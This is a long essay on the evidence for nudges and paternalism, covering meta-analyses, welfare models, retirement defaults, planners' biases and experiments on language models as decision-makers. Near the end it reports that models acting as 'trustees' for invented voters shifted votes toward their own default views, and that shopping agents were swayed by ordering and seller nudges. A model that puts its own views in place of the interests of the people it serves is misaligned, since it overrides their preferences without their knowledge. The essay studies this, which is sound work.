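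Ibrahim and colleagues' results are more troubling. A chatbot that agrees with everything people say doesn't teach them anything new about their friends, yet its users became less satisfied with their social lives. Still, a preference can change for the better without any new information, as when Diana comes to enjoy exercise. So if people's preferences change without their learning anything, that is a reason to suspect manipulation, but it isn't proof.

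A planner can also check people's approval against a measure of their well-being. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The longer break left people less lonely and more socially active. This evidence about the effects of AI use doesn't depend on whether users approve of their assistants. But the researchers recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to stop, so the experiment may have excluded those whose preferences AI had changed the most.

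## How much nudges change behavior, and when they raise welfare

Researchers have only begun to measure how chatbots change what people want, but they have tested ordinary nudges in hundreds of experiments. Nudges change behavior less than early studies suggested. A nudge can move average behavior in the intended direction and still reduce welfare, because it may mostly affect people who were already choosing well.

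### Average effects

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between the average outcomes of the nudged and control groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that about 67 percent of nudged people do better than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 percent if the nudge had no effect.

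Mertens et al. also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using several models of this bias and giving most weight to those that best predicted the published results. After this adjustment, the average effect of nudges was close to zero.

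| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | Average d after correction | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |

The "no evidence" in this reanalysis's title means that the question is open for all nudges together, because an average effect of zero and a nonzero one predict the data about equally well. For information nudges alone, zero predicts the data about 34 times as well. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, a nonzero average predicted the data about three times as well as zero. They also found that effects vary in every area except finance, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero. Szaszi, Higney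 and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

The corrections depend on assumptions about results that nobody has seen. Some of the models assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. If the curve is centered near zero, about half of all nudges would backfire. Since 91 percent of the estimates are positive, most of the failures must then have gone unpublished. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) proposes instead that few nudges backfire, most do very little, and a minority work well. The published results fit both explanations. A method that uses only the positive results and doesn't assume a bell curve gives an average of 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. But this average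 leaves out every nudge that backfired, so a planner can't use it to predict what a new nudge will do.

Any single average also combines very different interventions and outcome measures. The largest effect that Replication Index examines, a d of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days, a change that may not count as a nudge. Customers who finished their main dish all had the same recorded consumption, which made the standard deviation very small and d very large. The d for calories in the whole meal was about 0.80.

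### Government trials and newer evidence

Planners can avoid much of the publication problem by looking at every trial an organization ran. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) does this for two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges increased the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0 percent. In trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33.4 percent. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

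One weak study raises the academic average from 6.4 to 8.7 points. In this supermarket experiment, researchers told shoppers that organic and regular bananas cost the same, and the organic share of purchases rose from 25 to 76 percent. The research blog Data Colada objected that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned shoppers to the control group.

The government figure may also have some bias. DellaVigna and Linos had the complete record of trials, so they assumed that the units didn't report selectively. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (2024) questions this assumption. A unit could hand over every trial and still have chosen which outcomes to emphasize. Even so, an effect of 1.4 percentage points can be worthwhile for something as cheap as a letter. If an agency writes to a million people, about 14,000 more of them will act.

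Several recent syntheses of narrower topics also find that average effects shrink or vanish after correction:

- **Social norms.** Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, combined 89 randomized trials with 85,759 participants. The messages described what other people do or approve of, such as how many have booked a health check. They had a small average effect on health behavior, with a d of about 0.1, which disappeared after correction.
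- **Climate.** Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalyzed 144 estimates of attempts to change household and individual behavior without payments or rules. The average fell from 0.09 to zero. With a different set of correction models it was 0.06, and the data no longer showed whether the true average was zero. For the 11 estimates that the original researchers classified as nudges, the average fell from 0.35 to 0.17, which was also inconclusive.
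- **Clinicians.** *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) reviews nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about the goals of their care. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by about four. But the range of effects to expect in a new setting ran from cutting the odds by almost two-thirds to multiplying them by 47, and none of the randomized trials had a low risk of bias.

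Pooling more studies hasn't solved the problem. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was again indistinguishable from zero after correction. Most of the meta-analyses were low quality, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work.

Defaults are the most likely exception, and Szaszi and colleagues name them as one. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average d of 0.58 for defaults, but this is based on only 14 estimates, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. A planner in 2026 should therefore expect a percentage point or two from the kinds of nudges that government units have tested, and perhaps nothing from a typical information campaign, though defaults may have a much larger effect, at least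 at first.

Many trials also end too soon to show whether an effect lasts. In *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, Mehic (2026) found that nudges toward environmentally friendly behavior had significant effects up to 60 days after the intervention. After that, the effects weakened and varied more from study to study.

### Automatic saving over a career

Automatic enrollment in retirement plans is the best-known success of nudging, and Madrian and Shea found that it had a very large effect on participation among new employees. The effect on savings is much smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Automatic escalation raises a worker's contribution rate over time unless the worker opts out. The new policies covered only people hired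 after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

For each worker, they estimated how much money stayed in the retirement system after the worker left the firm. They converted this sum into the constant saving rate that would have produced it, and assumed that people would behave the same way in every later job. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as a reader of the early studies might have, gives an average increase in saving of 2.6 percent of income. The full calculation gives 0.6 percent. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

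Automatic enrollment alone raised saving by 0.6 percent of income, adding escalation to existing automatic enrollment raised it by 0.2 percent, and introducing both together raised it by 0.8 percent. Choi and colleagues give four main reasons why these effects are so small:

- **Other workers catch up.** People whose employer didn't enroll them automatically raised their contributions faster than people whose employer did.
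- **Many workers refuse escalation.** In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43 percent accepted the first scheduled increase and 29 percent the third. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85 percent.
- **Workers leave early.** Many lose some of their employer's contributions because they haven't stayed long enough to keep them.
- **Workers take the money out.** They withdrew 42 percent of balances when they left a firm.

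Present bias could explain both the initial success and the later withdrawals. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which the bias that makes workers passively accept the default also makes them spend the money once they can get it. If so, a planner who wants people to have more in retirement may have to restrict withdrawals, which goes beyond a nudge.

Nine firms are a small sample, and a smaller share of their employees accepted escalation than in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, where about 60 percent did. If Choi and colleagues assume Vanguard's acceptance rates, and that none of the additional people who accept would have raised their contributions anyway, escalation alone adds 0.9 percent of income and both policies together add 1.1 percent. Both figures are still well below what the early method implies.

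Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, concludes from the findings that automatic features are still helpful and do little harm. But the size of the increase in saving doesn't show whether it helped workers, because that depends on which workers saved more and whether they had been saving too little.

### Helping the wrong people

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, provide a model for working out who benefits. A consumer decides whether to buy something, such as a sugary drink, and buys it if

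v + γ + στ > p.

- v is what the drink is really worth to the consumer, in dollars.
- γ is the consumer's bias, or how much they overvalue the drink. It is negative if they undervalue it.
- τ is how much the nudge changes what the consumer is willing to pay. A warning label usually makes it negative.
- σ is the strength of the nudge. Here it is 0 without a label and 1 with one.
- p is the price.

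The choice distortion, γ + στ, is the gap between what a person would pay for the drink and v, what the drink is worth to them. The model assumes that v exists. Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit. If he doesn't, he has no v for a planner to measure, and the model can't be used to judge his choices.

Suppose half of consumers ignore their health and overvalue a drink by $2, while the other half are health-conscious and value it correctly. A planner introduces a warning label. The inattentive consumers ignore it, as they ignore other health advice. The health-conscious consumers overreact to it and would pay $2 less for the drink than before.

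| | Inattentive half | Health-conscious half | Mean distortion | Mean squared distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +$2 | $0 | $1 | 2 |
| Label | +$2 | −$2 | $0 | 4 |

The label removes the average distortion, but it doubles the loss. To see why the loss depends on the square of the distortion, suppose the drink sells for $4, which is also what it costs to make. In each half, 100 people value it at between $2 and $3, another 100 at between $3 and $4, and so on.

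1. Without the label, the inattentive people who value the drink at between $2 and $4 buy it, although it isn't worth the price to them. There are 200 of them, and they lose $1 each on average, or $200 in total.
2. With the label, these 200 people still buy it. The health-conscious people who value it at between $4 and $6 now don't, although they would have been better off with it. There are 200 of them too, and they also miss out on an average of $1 each.
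3. The total loss is now $400.

A larger distortion leads more people to make the wrong choice and also makes the average mistake more expensive, so doubling it quadruples the loss. If k is the number of sales lost for each dollar added to the price, here 200, the general formula is

loss = ½ · k · [(mean distortion)² + variance of distortions].

The variance measures how much distortions differ between people. In the example it rises from 1 to 4, which outweighs the fall in the squared mean from 1 to 0. With the label, 400 people make the wrong choice, up from 200. An evaluator who looked only at sales would miss this, because the shop sells exactly as many drinks as it would if nobody made mistakes.

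A nudge can also help without changing average behavior. Suppose two-thirds of consumers overvalue a product by $2 and one-third undervalue it by $2. Accurate information lowers the first group's valuation by $1 and raises the second group's by $2. The average change is zero, so an evaluator who looked only at the average effect would conclude that the information had failed, even though the mean squared distortion falls from 4 to about 0.67.

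### Taxes and prices

A tax can correct the average distortion but not the differences between people. In the drink example, a tax of $1 reduces the inattentive consumers' distortion to $1 and gives the health-conscious ones a distortion of −$1. This lowers the mean squared distortion to 1 and the loss from $200 to $100, if the tax revenue counts as a benefit to society. With the label in place, the average distortion is already zero, so the best tax is zero and the loss stays at $400. If the government can set the best tax in each case, the label's average effect does not matter, and the label helps only if it makes distortions more equal.

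A nudge that only corrects mistakes can still lower welfare if it leaves consumers with different biases. Suppose everyone overvalues a drink by $2. A $2 tax solves the problem. If a label then corrects the mistake for half of the consumers, no single tax suits everyone, because the right tax is now zero for that half and still $2 for the rest.

The average effect also matters less when a change in demand affects the price. If the supply of a product is fixed, a label that makes people less keen on it lowers the price until they buy as much as before, so the label can change who buys the product but not how much is sold. In most markets, the price change offsets some of the effect on how much people buy. A nudge that increases demand may also fail Camerer and colleagues' test of asymmetric paternalism, because it can raise the price for people who were already choosing well, even if it doesn't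 influence their choices.

### Experiments with car and drink labels

Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments to estimate how labels affect the average distortion and its variance. In each experiment, participants made choices first without labels and then with them, while a control group chose without labels both times. The control group's second answers showed how much people's valuations change randomly, so the researchers could separate this noise from the effect of the labels.

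In the car experiment, 1,267 Americans chose between hypothetical leases on a sedan that gets 23 miles per gallon and similar sedans that get 30.

1. Participants reported how far they drove and what they paid for gasoline.
2. They stated what they would pay for each car if gasoline were free. The researchers subtracted each person's own fuel costs to get the "true" value of the car to that person.
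3. Participants then chose between cars at various prices, knowing that they would have to pay for gasoline. The researchers counted any gap between these valuations and the true ones as bias.
4. Participants chose again, with one of four labels or none: the official miles-per-gallon label, the official estimate of average annual fuel costs, an estimate of their own fuel costs, or an environmental certificate.

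Participants earned between $1 and $10, depending on how well a randomly selected choice matched the true values.

In the drink experiment, 2,619 people chose between 12-packs of their favorite sugary drinks and sugar-free drinks with similar flavors. The labels were an enlarged nutrition table, a warning shaped like a stop sign, and a graphic health warning. About a fifth of participants received a pack they had chosen. The researchers had no objective measure of bias, so they estimated it from a nutrition quiz and from how strongly people agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should.

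The table gives the results for all labels combined. Positive distortions favor the less efficient car or the sugary drink. Total surplus is the combined gain to consumers, producers and the government, minus harm to others. The surplus figures for drinks come from applying Allcott and colleagues' formula to their rounded estimates.

| | Cars, per year | Drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | $135 | $2.56 |
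| Average harm to others | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average effect of labels | −$59 | −$0.43 |
| Standard deviation of labels' effects | $174 | $0.86 |
| Change in total surplus, no tax | −$0.07 | about +$0.10 |
| Change in total surplus, best tax | −$4.43 | about −$0.07 |

The labels moved average behavior in the intended direction in both experiments. They offset about 32 percent of the combined bias and harm to others for cars, and 11 percent for drinks. But the effects varied greatly between people. They had no clear relationship to bias for cars, and the drink labels had less effect on people with more bias.

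To get the change in surplus without a tax, Allcott and colleagues use

ΔW ≈ ½ · D′ · {ρ[(E[δ] + E[τ])² − E[δ]²] + 2Cov[δ, τ] + Var[τ]}.

Here δ is a person's bias plus the harm to others, E means the average, and D′ is the change in market share for each dollar added to the price, which is negative. The symbol ρ is the share of a tax that is passed on to the price, about 0.8 in both markets. The covariance, Cov[δ, τ], is negative if the label lowers valuations most among people with the largest distortions. For cars, the average effect alone would have raised surplus by $4.36 a year, but the remaining terms lowered it by $4.43, so the label reduced surplus by about $0.07 overall. With the best tax, the part of the formula that contains ρ disappears and only the loss remains.

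The graphic warning's average effect is misleading. The warning reduced demand for sugary drinks more than the nutrition table did, according to the estimates, but its effect was just over a third as large among people who said they "definitely" drank too many sugary drinks as among everyone else. On average, people said they would pay about $1 to keep the warning off a 12-pack, but would pay about $2 to have the nutrition table on it. The tabulated surplus figures leave out these preferences. If they were included, the nutrition table would produce large gains and the graphic warning large losses.

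### How far to trust these results

The settings were artificial. Nobody leased a car, participants chose between only two options at a time, and the labels were more prominent than they would be in a shop. Allcott and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to hold elsewhere, but they do expect variation between people to remain important, because distractions in real shops could make responses vary even more.

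The measures of bias are less secure. In the car experiment, the researchers measure bias as a conflict between two of a person's answers, and they assume that the answer about free gasoline is the reliable one. Someone who guessed carelessly at that question would appear biased even if their later choices were sensible. On average, participants seemed to ignore 44 percent of the difference in fuel costs, more than other studies have found. The researchers adjust for random errors in measured bias, but to do so they have to assume that these errors are unrelated to how people respond to labels.

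In the drink experiment, the researchers count consumers as unbiased if they know as much about nutrition as a dietitian and don't think they drink too many sugary drinks. They then assume that having less knowledge or self-control causes people to drink more. But people who especially love soda may drink a lot of it and also say they drink too much. In that case, the researchers would be counting some of these people's taste for soda as bias. Sugden's complaint about surveys of self-control also applies here, because people can agree that they should drink less soda without wanting a planner's help.

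These doubts affect some conclusions more than others. If the true average bias were smaller, the drink labels would produce a smaller gain without a tax, because there would be less bias to correct. The loss with the best tax depends on how much the labels' effects vary and on whether those effects are larger for people with more bias, not on the average bias. The researchers measured the variation by comparison with the control group, but they could only estimate the link with bias from the survey answers.

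### Nudges against taxes

In *Judging Nudging*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2023) get more favorable results for nudges. They collected 304 estimates from earlier studies of how nudges and prices affect smoking, flu vaccination and household energy use. They then calculated the tax or subsidy that would change behavior as much as the average nudge, and used it to infer the size of people's bias.

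| Market | Average effect of nudges | Annual gain from nudges | Annual gain from best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 14% lower demand | $127 per consumer | $97 per consumer |
| Flu vaccination | 13 points higher take-up | $29 per person | $65 per person |
| Electricity | 4.8% lower use | $108 per household | $974 per household |

In List and colleagues' model, a nudge can correct different people's biases by different amounts, but it doesn't make anyone pay for harm to others. A tax makes people pay for that harm but can't vary the correction from person to person. Nudges therefore do better when biases differ greatly between people, as they estimate for smoking, and taxes do better when the harm to others is large, as with carbon emissions from electricity. Their estimates for vaccination are too imprecise to show which policy is better.

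The main calculation assumes that a nudge removes at least part of people's bias. Allcott and colleagues describe this as a special case of their own model, in which the nudge reduces everyone's bias by the same proportion. In the drink example, a label that halved every bias would reduce the inattentive consumers' distortion from $2 to $1 without affecting the health-conscious ones, so the mean squared distortion would fall from 2 to 0.5. The label in the example did harm by making health-conscious people overreact, which this assumption rules out. List and colleagues also use differences between the average effects of many nudges to estimate how much one nudge's effects vary from person to person, but in Allcott and colleagues' data, the two are unrelated.

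List and colleagues also consider less favorable assumptions. If nudges deceive people instead of correcting them, taxes look even better, but the recommended policy in each market stays the same. If nudges make people feel guilty, the recommendation can change for cigarettes and vaccination, but not for electricity. The results also depend on the estimates of how much nudges change behavior. The average effect of 13 points on vaccination is far above the 1.4 points that government units achieved across all their trials. Vaccination may respond unusually well to nudges, but if selective publication inflated the estimate, the calculated bias and the gain from correcting it are probably too large.

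Planners could test the assumption of proportional correction in ordinary shops. Allcott and colleagues suggest comparing each customer's purchases before and after labels appear, then checking whether the labels had more effect on customers whose survey answers suggest larger biases. This is much more demanding than comparing total sales, and someone still has to decide which survey answers count as evidence of bias.

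## The planner's own ignorance, biases and values

Planners who decide between labels, taxes and bans usually lack much of the evidence they need. They fill the gaps with judgment, which reflects their own biases and values. An AI planner might calculate better than a human official, but experiments show that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have biases too.

### What the planner would need to know

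Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, ask when a planner should impose one option on everyone and when people should choose for themselves. They assume that everyone has true preferences, so their planner has an easier job than one who has to deal with Joe. The welfare that a policy loses is the average, over everyone affected, of

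Σ [u* − u(i)] · P(i),

where u* is the utility of the person's best option, u(i) is the utility of option i, and P(i) is the probability that someone with these preferences ends up with i under the policy. The formula multiplies the size of each loss by its probability. It is therefore not enough for a planner to know what people want and how often they make mistakes. The planner also has to know which people make which mistakes.

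Manski and Sheshinski apply this to medical guidelines, which work almost like mandates because insurers and courts often expect doctors to follow them. One American guideline on breast cancer recommends routine surveillance for women whose estimated five-year risk is below 1.7 percent, and more aggressive care, such as more frequent mammograms, for women above it. The tool that estimates the risk uses eight facts, including a woman's age and how many close relatives have had the disease. It leaves out how old those relatives were when they fell ill and how much the woman drinks, both of which her doctor may know. A doctor who judged risks perfectly could therefore do better than the guideline, but real doctors do not judge risks perfectly.

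Suppose the tool estimates a 1.5 percent risk for each of 1,000 women, so the guideline recommends surveillance for all of them. Actually, 800 have a risk of 1 percent and 200 have a risk of 3.5 percent. In Manski and Sheshinski's model, the harm from the wrong care is proportional to the distance between a woman's risk and the threshold. The harm is therefore 0.7 for each low-risk woman who gets aggressive care and 1.8 for each high-risk woman who gets only surveillance. The table compares the guideline with two hypothetical groups of doctors.

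| Who decides | Low-risk women with the wrong care | High-risk women with the wrong care | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guideline | 0 | 200 | 360 |
| Doctors who overtreat | 400 | 0 | 280 |
| Doctors who often miss high risks | 160 | 150 | 382 |

The doctors who overtreat make the most mistakes but do the least harm. A planner who knew only the error rates would pick the guideline, because following it leads to the fewest mistakes.

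The accuracy of doctors' risk estimates can be just as misleading. If the right care changes at a risk of 1.7 percent, a doctor who puts a 3.5 percent risk at 30 percent still chooses correctly, while one who puts a 1.8 percent risk at 1.6 percent does not. Psychologists have found for decades that statistical formulas predict illness better than clinicians do, even when the clinicians have extra information. Manski and Sheshinski accept this but don't think it settles the case for guidelines. Most of the studies compared yes-or-no predictions, which don't show whether a doctor would place a patient above or below such a threshold, and they didn't account for what patients want.

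### Planning under uncertainty

Even perfect trials of every option may not tell a planner whether to let people choose. Suppose treatment A helps 60 percent of patients and treatment B helps 50 percent. Manski proved in 1997 that if patients choose for themselves, the share helped could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. Both extremes are possible if 10 percent of patients would benefit from either treatment and each of the rest would benefit from only one. Everyone benefits if all patients choose a treatment that works for them, but only 10 percent benefit if everyone who needs a particular treatment picks the other one.

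Manski and Sheshinski complain that economists often get around this problem with convenient assumptions and then announce an optimal policy. They would rather have planners admit what they don't know and use a decision rule made for uncertainty. They mention three:

- **Subjective expected welfare:** judge how likely each possibility is, and choose the policy with the best average result.
- **Maximin:** choose the policy with the best worst case.
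- **Minimax regret:** choose the policy that could fall short of the best alternative by the least.

Manski and Sheshinski don't work out what these rules imply for people who make mistakes, but we can do so for the two treatments from their results. The table compares imposing treatment A with letting patients choose.

| What the planner assumes | Patients helped if they choose | Maximin | Minimax regret |
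|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how patients choose | 10–100% | Impose A: at worst 60%, against 10% | Impose A: at most 40 points short, against 50 |
| Patients are at least as likely to pick the better treatment for them as the worse one | 55–100% | Impose A: at worst 60%, against 55% | Let them choose: at most 5 points short, against 40 |

The assumption in the bottom row is weak, since even patients who chose by tossing a coin would satisfy it. It still reverses the choice under minimax regret, though not under maximin. A planner who admits ignorance can therefore often narrow the possibilities with modest assumptions, as Goldin and Reck did for workers who follow the default. But the planner also has to decide how much weight to give the worst case, which can't be determined from data on patients.

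### How people restrict other people's choices

Planners who have to rely on their own judgment may follow their own tastes. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this with 303 people in Cologne who decided which options a stranger could choose from. Each option paid one sum that day and another six months later. One menu offered €0 now and €15 later, €3 now and €10 later, or €5 now and €1 later, so taking more money now meant receiving less in total.

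The participants could remove one or two of the three options, or leave all three and send advice. They earned nothing from the decision. The strangers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare anyone the effort of resisting it.

Participants removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the most patient one 5 percent. About 38 percent of participants never removed anything in the main part of the experiment. Participants said that 65 percent of removals made the stranger better off and about a quarter made the stranger worse off, so most of the restrictions were paternalistic in the ordinary sense.

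These amateur planners seem to have restricted strangers' choices because they disapproved of impatience itself, not to correct present bias. In some rounds, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments by a week, so that no option offered immediate money. On the usual economic account of present bias, this delay removes the reason to intervene. Participants correctly expected it to make people more patient, but they restricted the strangers at least as much as they did without the delay.

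Participants paid some attention to what the strangers wanted. They imposed more patience on people who called themselves impatient and often regretted it than on people who were impatient and happy. But they also projected their own ideals. Ambuehl and colleagues found that participants who chose patiently for themselves imposed more patience on others, which fits Bernheim's jibe about workaholic economists. The opposite pattern might have emerged if people who know they give in to temptation had protected others by removing the options they take themselves.

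Participants also overestimated how much other people's choices would resemble their own. As a result, patient participants set stricter limits than impatient ones but expected those limits to affect about as many people. Regardless of their views on the policy's aims, they misjudged its effects.

Better information may only partly solve this problem. In the experiment in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), participants who learned what another person preferred still gave their own preference about as much weight as the other person's when they imposed an option. They were also more likely to impose an option if it carried no risk.

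Unlike laboratory participants, officials have colleagues, experts and published rules to restrain them. Still, the participants' decisions predicted which real policies they supported. Light drinkers, for example, were more in favor of raising alcohol taxes in a neighboring country, and voters with such views help choose officials.

### Whether officials make fewer mistakes

The economist Edward Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, thinks that evidence that people choose badly, which is usually used to support paternalism, should make us trust governments less. He argues that people make fewer errors when they have more reason to avoid them, and more errors when somebody else profits from misleading them.

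In his model, an activity such as smoking has a benefit B and a true cost C + ε, which is larger than B. People may wrongly think the cost is only C. They can raise their probability P of learning the truth by spending K(P) on time, effort or advice. Before investigating, they think the cost is equally likely to be C + ε or C − ε, so they keep investigating until

K′(P) = ½(C + ε − B),

where K′(P) is the cost of a small further increase in P. Glaeser gives three reasons why governments may do worse:

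- **Officials have less at stake.** An official cares about a citizen's welfare only β times as much as the citizen does, with β below 1. The right-hand side shrinks by this factor, so the official investigates less.
- **Officials are cheaper to persuade.** A tobacco firm has to mislead millions of smokers but only a few officials. Glaeser notes that the American health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000, while the drug company Pfizer alone later spent $2.96 billion on advertising in a year.
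- **Voters have little reason to learn.** If a citizen thinks there is a 5 percent chance that their vote will decide an election, which is far too high, they have one-twentieth as much reason to investigate as they would for a purchase. In a 1998 poll, 63 percent of Americans thought their government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, its health insurance program for older people.

Glaeser doesn't exempt nudges, because citizens can monitor a tax rate more easily than a campaign of persuasion. Viscusi and Gayer (2015) likewise argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that government policies suffer from the same behavioral failings that governments use to justify them.

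The best reply to Glaeser is that an official can investigate once for everybody, which he concedes could reverse his result. The official in his argument weighs the effort of learning against the harm to a single citizen. But if an official cares about each citizen only a thousandth as much as the citizen does, and is responsible for a million of them, the official has 1,000 times as much reason to investigate as any one citizen. Glaeser also concedes that governments may have better ways to learn, and that lobbying costs more when a policy needs approval from a legislature, an executive and courts.

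He adds that a government's advantage in learning would come from information being a public good, not from paternalism itself. The corrected average effect of information nudges is about zero, which weakens the case for governments simply sharing what they learn and leaving the decisions to people. The reply from scale works best for facts that are the same for everybody, such as whether a drug is toxic. It works much less well for pensions or desserts, where the answer depends on what each person wants.

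### How well language models choose

An AI system that makes good decisions could investigate on behalf of a million people and still consider each one separately. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one test, players repeatedly draw from four decks of cards and have to discover that the two with the largest immediate rewards lose money in the long run. All five models did better than the human players, and four came close to standard strategies for such problems.

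In another test, a coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on the color of the box that holds it. The models almost always picked the more common color, while people often failed to when the numbers of red and blue boxes were close. Three of the models earned more than people, GPT-4o earned about the same, and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned less because it bet so little.

People bet cautiously when six boxes were one color and four the other, and bet more as the odds improved. Two of the most successful models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90 percent of what they had whatever the odds. That is a good way to maximize the expected score, but with six boxes against four it carries a 40 percent chance of losing almost everything, a risk many people would refuse to take with their savings. The models were near-optimal for the goal the experimenters had set, but a planner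 also has to know whether that goal is right for the person.

Models do less well when nobody has told them exactly what to aim at. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two similar products on a shopping website. The researchers varied which product the model saw first and added nudges, such as a line calling one product a best seller. Thirty people faced the same choices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product.

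| | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, with equal ratings and prices | Seen first, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 | −47 |

Some of this is sensible behavior rather than bias, such as choosing the better-rated of two similar products or using a best-seller label to break a tie. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioral economists often show that choices change without measuring how much people lose, and the same criticism applies here. If two products are almost equally good, an agent that picks the worse one does little harm.

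The influence of order is harder to excuse, since order reveals nothing about the products. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose whichever product it saw first. GPT-5 showed no significant order effect when ratings and prices were equal, so better models may not have this weakness. But Cherep and colleagues also found that most models responded to which product was cheaper or better rated, and responded little to the size of the difference. A planner that ignores the size of differences can't weigh a large loss for a few people against a small gain for many.

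Telling a model that the user didn't trust experts helped, because expert recommendations then almost stopped working as nudges. But a stated preference tended to override everything else, so a model might accept a much worse product for a user who had only said they were on a tight budget.

These results also strengthen Glaeser's point about persuasion. A seller who finds a phrase that sways one popular model could influence everyone who shops with it, without having to persuade even a few officials.

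### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they think is best for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles for 100 invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As trustees, they scored how good a yes or a no would be for the voter in the short and long term. In one version, they gave a score uₜ from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added up

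U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅.

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. The discount factor α is near 1 for a farsighted trustee.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. On policies that divide experts, models acting as farsighted trustees moved toward these default views. The table shows the average share of votes that agreed with those views.

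| Model | As a delegate | As a farsighted trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |

Support for increasing immigration, for instance, rose from 59 to 92 percent of voters. Whether more immigration would be good for a voter depends partly on facts and partly on what that voter values. The models seem to have projected their own views onto the voters' interests, much as the patient people in Cologne did.

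On five topics where experts largely agree, including climate change and vaccination, the trustees moved toward the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. This is weaker evidence for trustees than it appears, because every model's default view already matched the experts' on these topics. The models may have been drawing on expertise in one case and prejudice in the other, or following their defaults in both, and a voter who knows only how the trustee voted can't tell which.

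The changes were largest for Republican and low-income voters. Fulay and colleagues could show how the trustees' votes changed, but not whether the votes served anyone's long-term interests, because the voters were fictional and there was no record of what had been good for them.

### Choosing a rule for a group

A planner who serves several people needs a rule for combining their preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on choices made on behalf of two people. In one case, the two people rated five options as follows.

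| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but you would hardly like it. D has the highest minimum, so it is best for whoever is less satisfied. When the user let the models decide how to combine the ratings, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D.

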